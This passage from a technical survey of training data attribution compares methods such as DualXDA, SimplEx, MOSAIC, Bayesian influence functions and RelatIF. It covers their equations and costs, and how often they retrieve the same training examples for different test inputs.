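The heatmaps on the training images don't add up in this way, since each lies on a different image. Let $m_k(x_i)$ be the LRP map of feature $k$ alone on training image $i$, with values that total $f_{i,k}$. By the same linearity, the training map is

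$$\lambda_{ic}\sum_k f_{*,k}\,m_k(x_i).$$

The maps $m_k(x_i)$ do not depend on the test input, which affects only how much weight each map gets. Suppose a training photograph of a dog has a muzzle feature of 2 and a leg feature of 1, with $\lambda_{ic}=0.5$. A test photograph with a muzzle feature of 3 and no leg feature gives a score of 3, all of it on the muzzle. Another with a muzzle feature of 1 and a leg feature of 4 also gives a score of 3, but with 1 on the muzzle and 2 on the legs. Doubling both features of the second test photograph would double the values in its map but keep the same pattern.

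So the test input can change the training map only through the proportions of its last-layer features. If the network has discarded a difference between two test dogs by that layer, that difference can't affect the map, and if the features within a class are nearly parallel, the maps are nearly identical. Choosing another class to explain changes only $\lambda_{ic}$, and hence the map's strength and sign. The last-layer gradient map differs in this respect because it also contains the test input's residual.

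The LRP version avoids one oddity of the Grad-Cos map, which is blank when the training image duplicates the test image. In the LRP version, the starting relevance of a duplicate is $\lambda_{ic}f_{i,k}^2$, so if $\lambda_{ic}$ is not zero, the map shows the image regions that produce the strongest features.

The resolution of these maps depends partly on how they are displayed. For the larger photographs, Yolcu and colleagues used VGG-16, an older image network, and made its heatmaps more legible with a rule that spreads relevance evenly over the inputs of each unit in the first ten layers. In those layers, the activations don't affect how relevance is distributed. A different test input can therefore move the marked region but can't change its fine detail.

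### Pairs of pixels

If a dog's ears and the grass light up in both images, a pair of heatmaps doesn't show whether ears matched ears and grass matched grass. BiLRP, from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), keeps this information. It explains the dot product of two images' features, $y=\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x_*)$, by scoring every pair made of one pixel from each image. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) writes the result as

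$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(y)=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\otimes\mathrm{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x_*)\big).$$

The operator $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one map by every entry of the other. A pair of pixels scores highly when both matter to the same features.

The two DualXDA heatmaps are the row and column totals of this table, apart from the factor $\lambda_{ic}$. LRP preserves totals, so the map of $\Phi_k(x_*)$ sums to about $\Phi_k(x_*)$. Adding up the table over the pixels of the test image therefore leaves $\sum_k\Phi_k(x_*)\,\mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))$, which is the training map above without its weight. DualXDA keeps only the totals, so it doesn't show which regions of the two images match.

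A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so the full table for a pair of photographs has about 2.5 billion entries, compared with about 100,000 for two heatmaps. The formula also requires an LRP map for every feature of each image, while DualXDA needs a single backward pass per image. In practice, people view BiLRP explanations as lines of varying thickness that connect regions of the two images.

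BiLRP alone is not a training data attribution method, because it does not weight an example by what it contributed to training, and it treats the two images symmetrically. It would suit a system that retrieves training images by plain feature similarity, since it would explain the same similarity score that the system uses to rank them.

### Rebuilding the test input from a mixture

SimplEx, the method of *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021), starts from the test input's features $h_*$ and looks for a mixture of examples that reproduces them:

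$$h_*\approx\sum_i w_i h_i,\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i w_i=1.$$

Because the last layer is linear, applying the same weights to the examples' class scores approximates the test input's class score. Each example's weight depends on the other examples, so two near-duplicates may split the weight that either would have received alone. No weight is negative, so no example can count against the prediction.

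The next step divides each example's role among its own input features. SimplEx moves the example gradually from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to its actual values, and adds up the derivatives of the network's features along the way. This extends Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution method that does the same for a single output. For input feature $p$ of example $i$ the result is a vector $j_{i,p}$, the part of the movement in feature space that $p$ caused. These vectors add up to $h_i-h_0$, where $h_0$ is the baseline's feature vector. The score of the input feature is the component of its vector along the direction of the test input:

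$$s_{i,p}=\frac{j_{i,p}\cdot(h_*-h_0)}{\lVert h_*-h_0\rVert^2}.$$

An input feature scores positively if it moves the example from the baseline towards the test input, and negatively if it moves the example away. When the mixture is exact, the products $w_i s_{i,p}$ sum to 1 over all examples and features.

The test input therefore affects the explanation in two ways, through the mixture weights and through the direction of projection. Only the direction can change the pattern on a given example. As in DualXDA, the map is a weighted sum of fixed maps, one for each coordinate of feature space, and the test input determines the weights. The baseline $h_0$ matters here too, because moving it changes the direction from it to every test input.

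The user chooses the examples, which need not come from the training set. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* gives the case of a doctor who wants to understand a risk model by comparison with patients the doctor knows. Using outside examples helps when the training data are confidential or unfamiliar. The mixture then shows what the test input resembles inside the network, but a patient who was not in the training data cannot have caused the prediction.

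### Influence over sparse features and patches

The three designs so far use the test input's features. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) returns to using its gradient. Its method, MOSAIC, explains vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text. MOSAIC divides an influence score among learned features and records where in the training example each feature acts.

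The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that Yao and colleagues insert at one layer of the model. An image reaches that layer as a grid of patches, and a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each patch or token, the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations from at most 128 of its 8,192 features, and the rest of the model runs on the reconstruction. Extra terms in the training objective push each feature to occupy a compact image region and to respond to the phrase that describes it.

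Let $r_{itj}$ be the activation of feature $j$ at position $t$ of training example $i$, and let $R_i$ collect all of these activations. With $\hat H$ an approximation to the Hessian, MOSAIC computes

$$P_i(R_i)=g_*^\top\hat H^{-1}g_i(R_i),\qquad A_{itj}=-\,r_{itj}\,\frac{\partial P_i(R_i)}{\partial r_{itj}}.$$

The gradients are taken with respect to the parameters above the autoencoder. The test gradient $g_*$ and $\hat H$ stay fixed while the activations of the training example vary. The minus sign follows Koh and Liang's convention, so a negative $A_{itj}$ means that feature $j$ makes the training example more helpful. Summing $A_{itj}$ over the patches of a region, or over the tokens of a phrase, gives the contribution of feature $j$ in that region or phrase.

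This is the derivative behind the pixel-level training map, taken with respect to sparse features and multiplied by their activations. A feature that is inactive in the training example therefore gets zero whatever its derivative, which ties the result to the example's content. A feature is active in the same places in a training image for every test input, so the test gradient can change only the size and sign of its scores there. In a training photograph of a medicine bottle on a wooden table, a bottle feature always occupies the same patches, but a test question about furniture could shift the weight from that feature to one for wood.

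The shares are first-order estimates and need not add up to the influence score, since $P_i$ is not a linear function of the activations. They also describe the model with the autoencoder in place, which can lower accuracy depending on the layer where it is inserted. In one of the models, Gemma, accuracy on questions about images was 59 per cent both without an autoencoder and with one at layer 19, but fell to 33 per cent with one at layer 12.

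The choice of $\hat H$ determines the direction $\hat H^{-1}g_*$ through which the test input acts. Yao and colleagues tried several approximations on about 600 million parameters. An iterative solver for the raw Hessian was so unstable that its top-ten lists after 10 and 160 steps shared no training examples. An approximation built from 32 example gradients did very well on numerical checks but barely rotated the test gradient, with a cosine of 0.987 between the vectors before and after, so the influence function was nearly a plain dot product. They settled on EK-FAC, which models the curvature layer by layer from statistics of activations and gradients.

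MOSAIC saves computation by first selecting the training examples whose gradients have the largest dot products with the test gradient, then computing full influence only for those. This filter drops examples with strongly negative dot products, so it tends to remove the harmful ones. Even with this shortcut, models of about two billion parameters nearly reached the limit of the single graphics processor that Yao and colleagues used.

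Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, split predictions over a different set of units: training examples, training steps and individual parameters. For training step $s$, parameter $q$ and training example $i$, the contribution is a product,

$$\phi^{\mathrm{test}}_{s,q}(x_*)\;\phi^{\mathrm{train}}_{s,q}(x_i).$$

The test factor is the derivative of the model's output for the test input with respect to the parameter, averaged over the parameters' movement during that step. The training factor is the training example's share of that movement. The prediction is the sum of the products of these two factors, the untrained network's output and a term for weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training. A numerical version reproduced every classification decision of three small networks. The decomposition shows which parameters carried the influence, but it yields no training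 map because it does not extend to the training example's pixels or words. Storing every term takes memory proportional to the product of the numbers of steps, parameters, training examples and outputs.

### Training tokens against test tokens

Influence between texts can be split more finely, into influence between tokens, without taking a derivative with respect to the input. This is possible because a language model predicts a text one token at a time, and its loss on the text is the sum of its losses on the tokens.

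Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, do this by sampling many networks close to the trained one. At each step of the sampling they move the parameters a little down the training loss, pull them back towards their trained values and add random noise. They record the loss on every token at each sampled network. The influence of token $s$ in training text $i$ on token $s'$ in test text $j$ is

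$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_{i,s}(\theta),\,\ell_{j,s'}(\theta)\big),$$

where the covariance runs over the sampled networks. If the two losses rise and fall together, a change that improves the model on one token tends to improve it on the other.

Close to the trained parameters, each loss is roughly linear, so the covariance of two losses is roughly $g_a^\top\Sigma\,g_b$, where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are their gradients and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the sampled parameters. When the loss has a well-defined minimum, $\Sigma$ approximates the inverse Hessian. Kreer and colleagues prove that the classical influence function is then the leading term of their version, which also includes higher-order effects and stays defined when the Hessian has no inverse, as is usual in neural networks.

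In Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". One run gives the scores for all pairs of tokens, whereas EK-FAC needs a separate scoring pass for each token. Most of the computation goes into running every training and test text through every sampled network. EK-FAC was about five times faster for a small image classifier, but the sampling method was about 100 times faster for the largest language models tested. The method's accuracy depends on the sampling, which is hard to do well in large networks. The strength of the pull towards the trained parameters also changes the quantity being estimated, and there is no settled way to choose that strength.

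Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of the calculation in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They start from a text the model generated and make two copies of the model. They train one copy for ten gradient steps to make the text more likely, and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. Each training token's score is the absolute difference between its log-likelihoods in the two copies.

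For small steps, this difference is proportional to $|g_*^\top F^{-1}g_s|$, where $g_s$ is the gradient of the training token's log-likelihood and $F$ is a diagonal matrix that stands in for the curvature. The expression inside the bars is symmetric in the two gradients, so updating on the output and measuring the change in the training data gives, to first order, the same value as the usual method of updating on the training data and measuring the change in the output. However, the absolute value removes the sign, so a training token that became more likely along with the output gets the same score as one that became less likely by the same amount.

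When the model wrote that ancient Rome was "centered on the city of Rome", the top-ranked training passage contained the same phrase, and the method marked it. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained a model without the highest-ranked passages for four generated texts. The loss on those texts rose more than when they removed passages chosen by rival methods. This supports the ranking of passages, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that the marked tokens played a causal role. Every explanation requires two passes over the training data, so they used small models and at most 230 million tokens of text.

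In both methods, a mark on a training token concerns that token as a prediction target. In the training sentence "The capital of France is Paris", a high mark on "Paris" means that learning to predict this word here is linked to the test output. The mark doesn't show whether "France" or "capital" mattered as context. A derivative with respect to the input words would estimate that. In image classification, the loss on a training photograph can't be split in the way a sentence's loss is split by token, because all of it comes from one label.

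### Matching patches for image generators

Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) pair patches of the generated image with patches of the training images. They start from the theoretical result that if an ideal noise remover sees only a small neighbourhood at a time, its output at each location is a weighted average over all training patches, with weights given by an explicit formula. They use these weights as influence scores.

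The method adds noise to the generated image again and takes a patch $b_t$ from it, where $t$ indexes the noise level. The score of training patch $u$ is

$$\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert b_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\!\big(-\lVert b_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)},$$

where $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is the factor by which the noising process shrinks the original image, $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is the variance of the noise, and the sum runs over all training patches. The scores for one location add up to 1, so the training patches compete. With only two patches, at squared distances of 1 and 2, the closer one gets 99 per cent of the score at a noise variance of 0.1 and 73 per cent at a variance of 0.5. For the score of a whole training image, the method adds up its 100 best patches at every location and averages over five noise levels.

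The marks depend more on the test input here than in any design above. Changing one corner of the generated image changes which training patches match that corner, with no class label or feature layer involved. But the formula doesn't include the trained model, so it gives the same attribution for every model trained on the same images, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

The image-level scores still predict the results of retraining fairly well. Zhao and colleagues retrained diffusion models on random halves of a dataset and correlated the resulting losses with those the scores implied. On a 5,000-image subset of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.08 for cosine similarity of raw pixels and 0.27 for the best method with access to the model's gradients. The gap was wider on photographs of faces, where the correlation was 0.17 for the scores and 0.23 for the gradient method.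 They interpret this as a sign that different models generalise from the same data in similar ways. That is plausible for typical behaviour, but the method could not detect behaviour peculiar to one model. The retraining tests also cover only whole images, not individual patches.

Storing a 21 by 21 patch around every pixel for comparison would take too much memory, because it multiplies the size of the dataset by 441. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by sliding each generated patch over the training images as a convolution filter.

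### Replacing the test input with a concept or an endpoint

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that a single test input can be too specific, because it draws attribution towards training texts that share its wording when the person asking cares about a broader behaviour such as malice or flattery. In response to a test prompt about revenge, the model gave a violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions attributed this answer to training texts about legal terms and tax relief.

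Their alternative replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of a concept. A concept is a direction $v$ in the activations $a$ of some layer, such as the direction that distinguishes malicious replies from ordinary ones. The score is

$$S_v(z,x_*)=\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x_*)\big)^\top H^{-1}g(z).$$

By the chain rule, the concept's gradient is $K(x_*)^\top v$, where $K(x_*)$ contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. There is no longer a separate loss for the answer's wording, and the gradient depends on the test input only through $K(x_*)$.

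Two approximations remove the dependence on the test input. Kowal and colleagues first replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which gives $v^\top K(x_*)K(x)^\top\nabla_a L(z)$. They then replace the product $K(x_*)K(x)^\top$ with the identity as well, which leaves $v\cdot\nabla_a L(z)$, a number that is the same for every test input. The projection difference takes even less compute. It compares the concept's activation on the training answer with its activation on the model's own answer to the same prompt. The vector filter takes the least compute and uses only the activation on the training answer, $v\cdot a(z)$.

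Setting the product to the identity is a drastic simplification, because the product describes how an update on one text carries over to another. The experiments show some of the consequences. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned language models on datasets in which half the examples contained faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code, removed the examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained. Concept Influence reduced malicious behaviour the most. The simplified versions did well when the training data resembled the test prompts, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on very different data, such as mathematics problems with wrong solutions.

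On a real collection of assistant conversations, however, the vector filter did best. A model trained on the 5 per cent of the data that the filter ranked safest matched the full dataset's score of 67 for following instructions and scored 0.8 instead of about 2.3 for malicious behaviour. The filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 training examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. A score that does not use a test input may therefore be enough for cleaning a dataset, but it cannot explain why the model gave one answer and not another.

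Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, use no test input at any stage. They measure how far an example moves the model towards the parameters $\theta_{\mathrm{end}}$ that it has at the end of training. Let $\Delta_t$ be the total update at step $t$, and $\Delta_{t,i}=-\eta_t\,g(z_i)$ the part due to example $i$. The influence of the example is

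$$2\,\Delta_{t,i}\cdot(\theta_{\mathrm{end}}-\theta_t)-\Delta_{t,i}\cdot\Delta_t .$$

These values sum over the batch to the reduction in squared distance to the endpoint. Suppose a model's only parameter is at 0 and will end at 10, and two examples move it by 3 and by −1. Their influences are 54 and −18, which sum to 36, the drop in squared distance from 100 to 64.

In practice, Nishida and colleagues work from saved checkpoints and treat all the examples between two checkpoints as if the model had been trained on them at the first. On the smallest model, the correlation between this approximation and the exact values was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late. Across 18 training runs, literary texts pointed more towards the endpoint early on, and scientific and technical texts did so later. The score depends on the stage of training, but it gives no information about a particular prediction.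 A high score also doesn't mean that an example was good for the model, because the endpoint includes any faults the model acquired during training.

Differentiating either score with respect to the words of a training example would produce a training map. Task-agnostic influence and the low-compute concept scores use a fixed direction in place of the test gradient, so each training example would have the same map for every test input.

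### The designs side by side

| Design | What it divides or measures | Where the test input enters | Unit marked | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualXDA | Class score of a support vector machine | Last-layer features; the explained class affects only strength and sign | Pixels of both images | Fitting the classifier once, then two LRP passes per pair of images |
| BiLRP | Dot product of two images' features | Features of the test image and their LRP maps | Pairs of pixels | An LRP map for every feature; billions of pairs for full-size photographs |
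| SimplEx | Features of the test input | Mixture weights and direction of projection | Input features of chosen examples | A new mixture for each test input; many gradients per example |
| MOSAIC | Influence on the test loss | Test gradient, adjusted for curvature | Sparse features at patches and words of the training example | Training an autoencoder and estimating curvature |
| ExPLAIND | Model output | Gradient of the test output at every training step | Parameters and training steps | Memory for steps × parameters × examples × outputs |
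| Bayesian influence functions | Covariance of token losses | Losses on the test tokens across sampled networks | Pairs of training and test tokens | Running all texts through every sampled network |
| Bidirectional updates | Change in the likelihood of training tokens | Direction of the updates | Training tokens | Two passes over the training data per output |
| Patch matching | Weights of an ideal noise remover | Patches of the generated image | Pairs of patches | Comparing each patch with all training patches |
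| Concept Influence | Activation of a concept | Derivatives of the activations; absent from the cheap versions | Whole training examples | About 20 minutes per 1,000 examples, or one minute for the cheapest version |
| Task-agnostic influence | Progress towards the final parameters | Nowhere | Whole training examples | Gradients at many saved checkpoints |

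## Whether different test inputs retrieve different training examples

A training data attribution method selects training images before anyone draws maps on them, so researchers can measure how much the selection varies between test inputs without drawing any maps. If the method selects the same few images for every test input, the explanation will always be about those images, even if the maps on them change.

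### Outliers that rank first for many test inputs

Barshan and colleagues observed that influence functions often return outliers and mislabelled examples, on which the model has a high loss. They illustrated this with a linear classifier for points in a plane. One outlier was the most influential training example for every test point in a large region. For every other test point, the most influential was one of only five other high-loss examples.

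High-loss examples have large gradients, so changing the weight of one moves the parameters far enough to affect the loss on almost any test input. A typical example moves the parameters only slightly, so it has a large influence only on test inputs whose gradients align with that movement.

The effect also appeared in a network that predicted the language of a surname from its letters. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", influence functions returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". These names have little in common with "Vasyukov" except their label.

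RelatIF, the remedy that Barshan and colleagues proposed, limits how far the parameters may move. Suppose we may change the weight of one training example, but only so much that the parameters shift by a distance of at most $\delta$. We want the example that changes the test loss the most. To first order, changing the weight of $z$ by $\epsilon$ shifts the parameters by $-\epsilon H^{-1}g(z)$ and changes the test loss by $-\epsilon\,S_{\mathrm{IF}}(z,z_*)$. The limit on the shift means that

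$$|\epsilon|\le\frac{\delta}{\lVert H^{-1}g(z)\rVert}.$$

The change in test loss is proportional to $\epsilon$, so it is largest at this limit. The factor $\delta$ is the same for every training example and drops out of the ranking, which leaves

$$S_{\mathrm{Rel}}(z,z_*)=\frac{S_{\mathrm{IF}}(z,z_*)}{\lVert H^{-1}g(z)\rVert}=\lVert g(z_*)\rVert\,\cos\!\big(g(z_*),\,H^{-1}g(z)\big).$$

The length of $g(z_*)$ is fixed for a given test input, so RelatIF ranks training examples by an angle. An outlier no longer ranks higher just because it moves the parameters far. For the test input "Vasyukov", RelatIF returned Russian names ending in "kov", including "Gasyukov" and "Tsayukov".

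A variant of RelatIF limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the parameter shift. It divides each training example's influence by the square root of that example's self-influence, $\sqrt{S_{\mathrm{IF}}(z,z)}$.

Both versions turn into Grad-Cos when the damping is heavy. Damping replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, and if $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue of $H$, the inverse is close to $I/\lambda$. The influence is then about $g(z_*)\cdot g(z)/\lambda$ and the parameter shift has length $\lVert g(z)\rVert/\lambda$. Dividing one by the other cancels $\lambda$:

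$$S_{\mathrm{Rel}}(z,z_*)\approx\frac{g(z_*)\cdot g(z)}{\lVert g(z)\rVert}=\lVert g(z_*)\rVert\,S_{\mathrm{GC}}(z,z_*).$$

In the variant, the denominator is about $\lVert g(z)\rVert/\sqrt\lambda$, which leaves a constant factor of $1/\sqrt\lambda$ and the same ranking.

With little damping, RelatIF and Grad-Cos can rank training examples differently. Let $H$ be a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and let the test gradient be (1, 1). For training gradients of (1, 1) and (4, 1), undamped RelatIF gives cosines of 0.86 and 1, while Grad-Cos gives 1 and 0.86. The order under RelatIF flips at $\lambda=2$, and at $\lambda=100$ its cosines match those of Grad-Cos to two decimal places. With damping this heavy, the curvature hardly affects the ranking, so one could skip the Hessian and use Grad-Cos. That would save a lot of computation, because RelatIF needs the length of $H^{-1}g(z)$ for every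 training example.

### Counting the distinct examples

To measure repetition, Barshan and colleagues retrieved the top training examples for each of 10,000 test images and counted the distinct examples across all the lists. They tested a logistic regression on handwritten digits (MNIST) and a small convolutional network on photographs (CIFAR-10). The last column in the table gives the count expected if the lists were drawn at random, calculated from the standard training set sizes of 60,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

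| | Influence functions | RelatIF | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, top example | 2,704 | 8,582 | about 9,200 |
| Digits, top five | 4,984 | 29,317 | about 33,900 |
| CIFAR-10, top example | 2,279 | 8,264 | about 9,100 |
| CIFAR-10, top five | 4,869 | 26,381 | about 31,600 |

With influence functions, each CIFAR-10 training image that ranked first did so for four or five test images on average. Images therefore repeated often, but the results were far from identical across test inputs. A few images may also rank first for hundreds of test inputs, which the average would not show. RelatIF repeated examples about as often as random selection would, and it returned examples that the models fitted well. The mean probability for the top-ranked digits was 0.93, up from 0.17 with influence functions.

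A high count alone is not evidence of quality, since random lists score highest. Barshan and colleagues therefore also tested how the retrieved examples affected the model. For each of 100 test digits, they removed the top-ranked training example and retrained. The test loss changed by 0.0106 on average with influence functions and by 0.0084 with RelatIF, a gap smaller than the standard error of either figure. But removing the example chosen by influence functions moved the parameters about ten times as far. RelatIF thus found examples that had a similar effect on the test digit's loss but changed the model much less overall.

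RelatIF mostly retrieves training images other than the test image's nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, at most 5.6 per cent of the images in its lists were also among the nearest neighbours. The overlap was 26 to 35 per cent on the digits, where the model is linear and similar pixels matter more.

### The class test and the subclass test

Another check on the retrieved examples is Hanawa and colleagues' identical class test, which requires the top-ranked training example to belong to the class that the network predicted for the test input. If the network classifies a photograph as a frog, for example, the top-ranked training example should also be a frog.

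The identical subclass test is harder. It is the merged-class experiment in which the residual alone did no better than chance. If a network has learned only merged classes, such as animal and vehicle, the top-ranked training example for a test photograph of a frog should still be a frog, not just any animal. The test covers only inputs that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out the mistakes people most want explained.

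Grad-Cos did best in Hanawa and colleagues' trials, but a larger comparison in 2025 had different results. Yolcu and colleagues, who developed DualXDA, ran both tests on nine methods, with 2,000 test images from each of three datasets. They scored each method by the share of its top five training images that came from the right class or subclass.

On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, most methods scored below 0.2 on the class test. The exceptions were TracIn, representer values, DualXDA, and a version of influence functions that uses only the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. DualXDA scored a perfect 1, but this provides little information because the signs of its weights almost guarantee that only training images of the predicted class count in favour of the prediction.

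Grad-Cos is among the methods that scored below 0.2, perhaps partly because Yolcu and colleagues compressed each gradient of a network with 25.6 million parameters to 128 random projections. After this compression, the cosine between two unrelated gradients varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09. Among tens of thousands of training images, the highest cosine for an unrelated image would be about 0.35, enough to outrank a relevant image whose true cosine is 0.2. Such severe compression can't explain every low score, since at least one other method that scored poorly used far more projections. But the Grad-Cos score shouldn't count as a refutation of Hanawa and colleagues' result for the full gradient.

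No method scored above 0.8 on the subclass test with the animal photographs. DualXDA came second, with scores between 0.45 and 0.70 depending on the penalty $C$. Yolcu and colleagues merged dissimilar classes in pairs, so a method that always found the right pair and then guessed between its two classes would score about 0.5. DualXDA's lowest scores were no better than that and came from sparse settings, in which so few training images receive any attribution that the top five for every test input of a class come from much the same pool. With less sparsity it scored higher, and on handwritten digits its score rose from 0.72 to 0.96.

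### A fixed image for each class

Both tests evaluate the retrieved examples for one test input at a time, so they can't detect when different inputs retrieve the same examples. A method that always returns the same image for each predicted class, chosen from that class, would pass the class test perfectly, although it would explain every "frog" prediction with the same image of a frog. A method that returns one fixed image for each original class would even pass the subclass test.

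The table shows what several hypothetical methods would score on CIFAR-10 if the network classified every test image correctly. The six animal classes are merged into one class and the four vehicle classes into another. The last column gives the number of different top-ranked training images for the 1,000 test images of frogs.

| What the method returns | Class test | Subclass test | Distinct images for 1,000 frogs |
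|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed image for each merged class | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| One fixed image for each original class | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A random image of the right original class | 1 | 1 | about 906 |
| A random image from the whole training set | 0.52 | 0.1 | about 990 |

The count separates the fixed image from the others if it covers test inputs of a single class. Barshan and colleagues counted over all classes together. Their figures rule out one image per class, which would have given a count of ten, but don't show how much repetition each class had. The third method in the table also scores well everywhere, though it uses only the test frog's class. Detecting this requires evidence that the retrieved images affected the particular prediction, such as evidence from retraining.

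Top-k overlap measures repetition in whole lists. Let $R_k(a)$ be the set of the $k$ highest-ranked training examples for test input $a$. The overlap between two test inputs is

$$O_k(a,b)=\frac{|R_k(a)\cap R_k(b)|}{k}.$$

The overlap between two test inputs' top-$k$ lists is 1 when the lists contain the same training examples in any order, and 0 when they have none in common. For two random lists of $k$ examples from a training set of $n$, the expected overlap is $k/n$. The overlap depends on $k$, because two test inputs may have different top five examples and still share most of their top thousand.

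### Overlap between generated images

In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training examples retrieved for different generated images overlap. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, on paintings in ten styles (ArtBench10) and on captioned photographs (COCO). For each generated image, they took the top 2 per cent of the training data as ranked by each attribution method, which is 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. They compared these lists for all pairs of images in batches of 20. Random lists would overlap by 2 per cent.

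They also removed the training examples listed for all 20 images, retrained the model from scratch and generated the images again from the same random seeds. Diffusion models normally produce nearly the same image from the same seed even when trained without a random 40 per cent of their data. If an image changes more than that, the removed data probably mattered to it. The removal score in the table is the probability that an image changed more after this removal than after a random one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than random.

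| Method | Overlap, CIFAR-10 | Overlap, paintings | Overlap, captioned photographs | Removal score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.50 |
| Match of class or caption | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 0.57 |
| Image similarity (CLIP) | 5.9% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 0.66 |
| Influence functions (D-TRAK) | 3.6% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.70 |
| Influence functions (DAS) | 3.9% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.79 |
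| Unlearning (Forward-INF) | 10.9% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.54 |
| Unlearning (AbU) | 32.0% | 39.6% | 25.9% | 0.55 |
| Unlearning (MUCS) | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 0.90 |

The three unlearning methods train a copy of the model to do badly on the generated image and check which training images the copy also does worse on. With AbU, two unrelated CIFAR-10 images shared about 320 of their 1,000 most influential training images, an overlap of about 32 per cent. Most methods' overlap stays between 2 and 7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues' method, MUCS, had one of the lowest overlaps and the highest removal score. On the other two datasets, its overlap was still far below AbU's, but not lower than that of most other methods.

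The gap between MUCS and AbU may exist because MUCS uses the same random noise to measure a training image's loss before and after unlearning, and because it divides the change by the sum of the two losses. The division keeps images with unusually high losses from dominating every list, much as RelatIF does for examples with long gradients. When Serrà and colleagues drew fresh noise for each measurement, their removal scores on captioned photographs fell by 19 per cent on average. They did not report how this affected the overlap.

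The removal scores are weaker evidence of specificity than they seem, because the training data listed for all 20 images is removed together. An image may have changed because of the removal of data that ranked highly for a different image. When a method's lists overlap heavily, fewer training images are removed in total, which probably lowers AbU's score somewhat.

The low overlaps have a limitation too, because the average covers all pairs regardless of class. If a method picked 1,000 paintings at random from the 5,000 in the right style, two generated images of the same style would share 20 per cent of their lists, and two of different styles would share nothing. With ten equally common styles, a tenth of the pairs have the same style, so the average would be 2 per cent, the same as for random lists. The match of class for paintings, which uses only the style, comes close to this case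 in the table, with an overlap of 1.9 per cent. An overlap near the random level therefore rules out a small set of images that dominates every list, but the lists may still depend only on the class. To detect that, the average would have to cover only pairs within a class.

### Answer format in language models

Questions put to a language model have no class labels, but their answers often share a format. Many tests of factual knowledge use multiple choice, for example, so a training example whose gradient resembles the test question's may share its subject or only the use of lettered answers. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated subject from format. They wrote five question sets, on subjects such as school science, arithmetic and computer code, in seven answer formats each. The formats fell into three groups: true or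 false (or yes or no), a choice of four options, and structured text in JSON. This gave 35 datasets, so two examples could share a question set, a format, both or neither.

For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the parameters tied directly to the vocabulary, so that shared answer words such as "True" could not produce the similarity by themselves. They then averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples from two datasets $A$ and $B$, and divided by the typical similarity within each:

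$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}.$$

Here $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average cosine between the datasets, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the averages within them. The division corrects for noise in individual gradients. For example, if the average cosine is 0.05 within each dataset and 0.02 between them, the corrected value is 0.4.

The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between datasets with different questions but the same kind of answer, and about 0 between datasets with the same questions but different kinds of answer. This held across eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early in training onwards.

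The same pattern appears in LESS, a method that selects training data for a target test by the cosine similarity of their gradients. Kim and colleagues examined its published selections, each containing 13,533 examples from a pool of 270,000. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for a multiple-choice test as in the pool. Step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common in the selection for a test that calls for worked reasoning, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for a short-answer test.

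The retrieved examples thus change with the test input, but in these experiments they depend on the format of its answer. Answer format plays much the same role here as the class label does for images. Similar training examples could be retrieved for a chemistry question and a history question if both are multiple-choice.

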